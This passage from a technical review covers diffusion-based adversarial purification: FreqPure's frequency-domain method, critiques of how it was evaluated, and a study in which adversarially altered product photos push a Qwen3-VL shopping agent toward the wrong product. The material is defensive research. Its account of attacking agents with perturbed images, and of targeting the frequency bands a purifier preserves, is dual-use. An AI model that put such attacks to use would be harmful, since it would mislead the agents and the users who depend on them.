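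The researchers tested the network against informed attackers, using its gradients, BPDA, and two attacks that adjust their own step size. The BPDA test looks too weak to be informative. With a budget five times as large, the network still scored 47.2 per cent, only about 8 points below its result under PGD at the ordinary budget. Such a large budget should do far more damage. All the experiments used 32-pixel images, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

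### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps. A defender can use one as a purifier by adding enough noise to an image to mask the attacker's perturbation, then having the model remove the noise before the image goes to the classifier.

The noise is equally strong at every frequency, whereas a photograph's amplitude falls roughly as 1/f. If the two are equal at 28 cycles per image, the photograph is four times as strong as the noise at 7 cycles and a quarter as strong at 112. The purifier therefore has to generate most of the fine detail anew but can recover the low-frequency content with less damage.

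Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, object that purification unnecessarily damages even the low-frequency content. They prove that the damage grows at every frequency as the purifier adds more noise, which makes the noise level hard to choose. On ImageNet, raising an older purifier's noise level from 0.2 to 0.3 increased accuracy under attack from 40.6 to 48.2 per cent. At 0.4 it fell back to 41.7 per cent, and accuracy on clean pictures dropped from 72.9 to 61.7 per cent.

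Their method, FreqPure, copies low-frequency information from the attacked picture into each cleaning step:

1. The diffusion model estimates what the clean picture looks like.
2. A Fourier transform splits this estimate and the attacked picture into amplitudes and phases.
3. Below a chosen frequency, the attacked picture's amplitudes replace those of the estimate.
4. Below a second chosen frequency, the estimate's phases may differ from the attacked picture's phases only by a limited amount.
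5. The method rebuilds the picture, adds a smaller amount of noise and repeats.

The method lets the phases change somewhat because Pei's team found that perturbations disturb phases at all frequencies but hardly change low-frequency amplitudes. It relies on the attacker doing little damage at low frequencies, so the preserved amplitudes and phases are an obvious target for an attacker who knows this.

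The researchers tested FreqPure with attacks that take the purifier into account. Because purification is random, the attacks average their gradients over 20 runs. The next table compares FreqPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10, at an attack budget of 8/255, with the best result in each row from three adversarially trained networks of the same design.

| Attack | FreqPure | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
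| None | 92.2% | 88.6% |
| BPDA | 89.1% | – |
| AutoAttack | 77.4% | 63.4% |
| PGD | 59.4% | 66.0% |

A defence should be judged by its result against the most effective attack, so the figures to compare are 59.4 and 63.4 per cent. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, usually does more damage than PGD, as it did to the adversarially trained networks. It did much less damage than PGD to FreqPure, probably because it works poorly with the purifier's randomness or its approximate gradients. A test with BPDA alone would have made FreqPure look almost unbreakable.

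On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, FreqPure scored 59.8 per cent under PGD, compared with 39.1 per cent for the best adversarially trained network. That lead is less certain than it looks because the attack ran for 20 steps, rather than the 200 used on CIFAR-10, and the adversarially trained networks date from 2019 and 2020. Pei and colleagues concede that nobody can yet compute a purifier's gradients both quickly and accurately, so a better attack might lower all of these figures.

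The tests are also small because the attacks take a lot of computation. Pei's group measured accuracy under attack on 512 pictures, and that sample size alone leaves an uncertainty of about 2 points. *NADD* (2026) proposes another diffusion purifier, also tests it with attacks averaged over 20 runs, and uses 512 pictures for the same reason.

*MANI-Pure* (2025) uses FreqPure's cleaning steps but shifts more of the purifier's noise to the frequencies where the perturbation is expected. This makes the defense depend even more on the attacker perturbing those frequencies. *Defending Against Frequency-Based Attacks with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes attacks that alter a picture's amplitudes or phases directly. Such an attack on the band that FreqPure preserves would be a harder test than the standard pixel attacks.

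### Purifying what a shopping agent sees

Lin and colleagues tested purifiers that process images before they reach an agent built on Qwen3-VL, which picks one of five products from a web page. The attacker altered the photograph of a wrong product by up to 64/255, a change people can see. Of the eight types of perturbation, five were low-frequency and three were designed to survive compression and resizing.

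With a diffusion purifier, the agent chose correctly on 85 per cent of attacked pages. With simple filters that lowered accuracy on clean pages no more than the purifier did, including JPEG, it chose correctly on at most 40 per cent. With JPEG at quality 10, the figure was 68 per cent, but accuracy on clean pages fell by 7.5 points, compared with 3 for the purifier. The test covered just 60 pages, but the gap is too large to be chance.

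These attackers knew the agent's model but not the purifier. The researchers also built an attack that optimises through the defence, and they treat accuracy under that attack as an upper limit on the defence's true robustness. The purifier has no special rule for low frequencies. It normally adds extra noise to the regions the model attends to, but one fixed noise level for the whole page worked just as well.

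Purification can also destroy detail that an agent needs. Diffusion purifiers often shrink their input to 256 by 256 pixels, the size their model was trained on. Shrinking blurs small letters before the purifier adds any noise. On photographs containing text, purifying at this size lowered accuracy by 35.7 points even without an attack. Purifying the same photographs in overlapping tiles at full size lowered accuracy by 4.0 points when the agent took a vote over 20 purified copies, and by 10.8 points when it averaged four.
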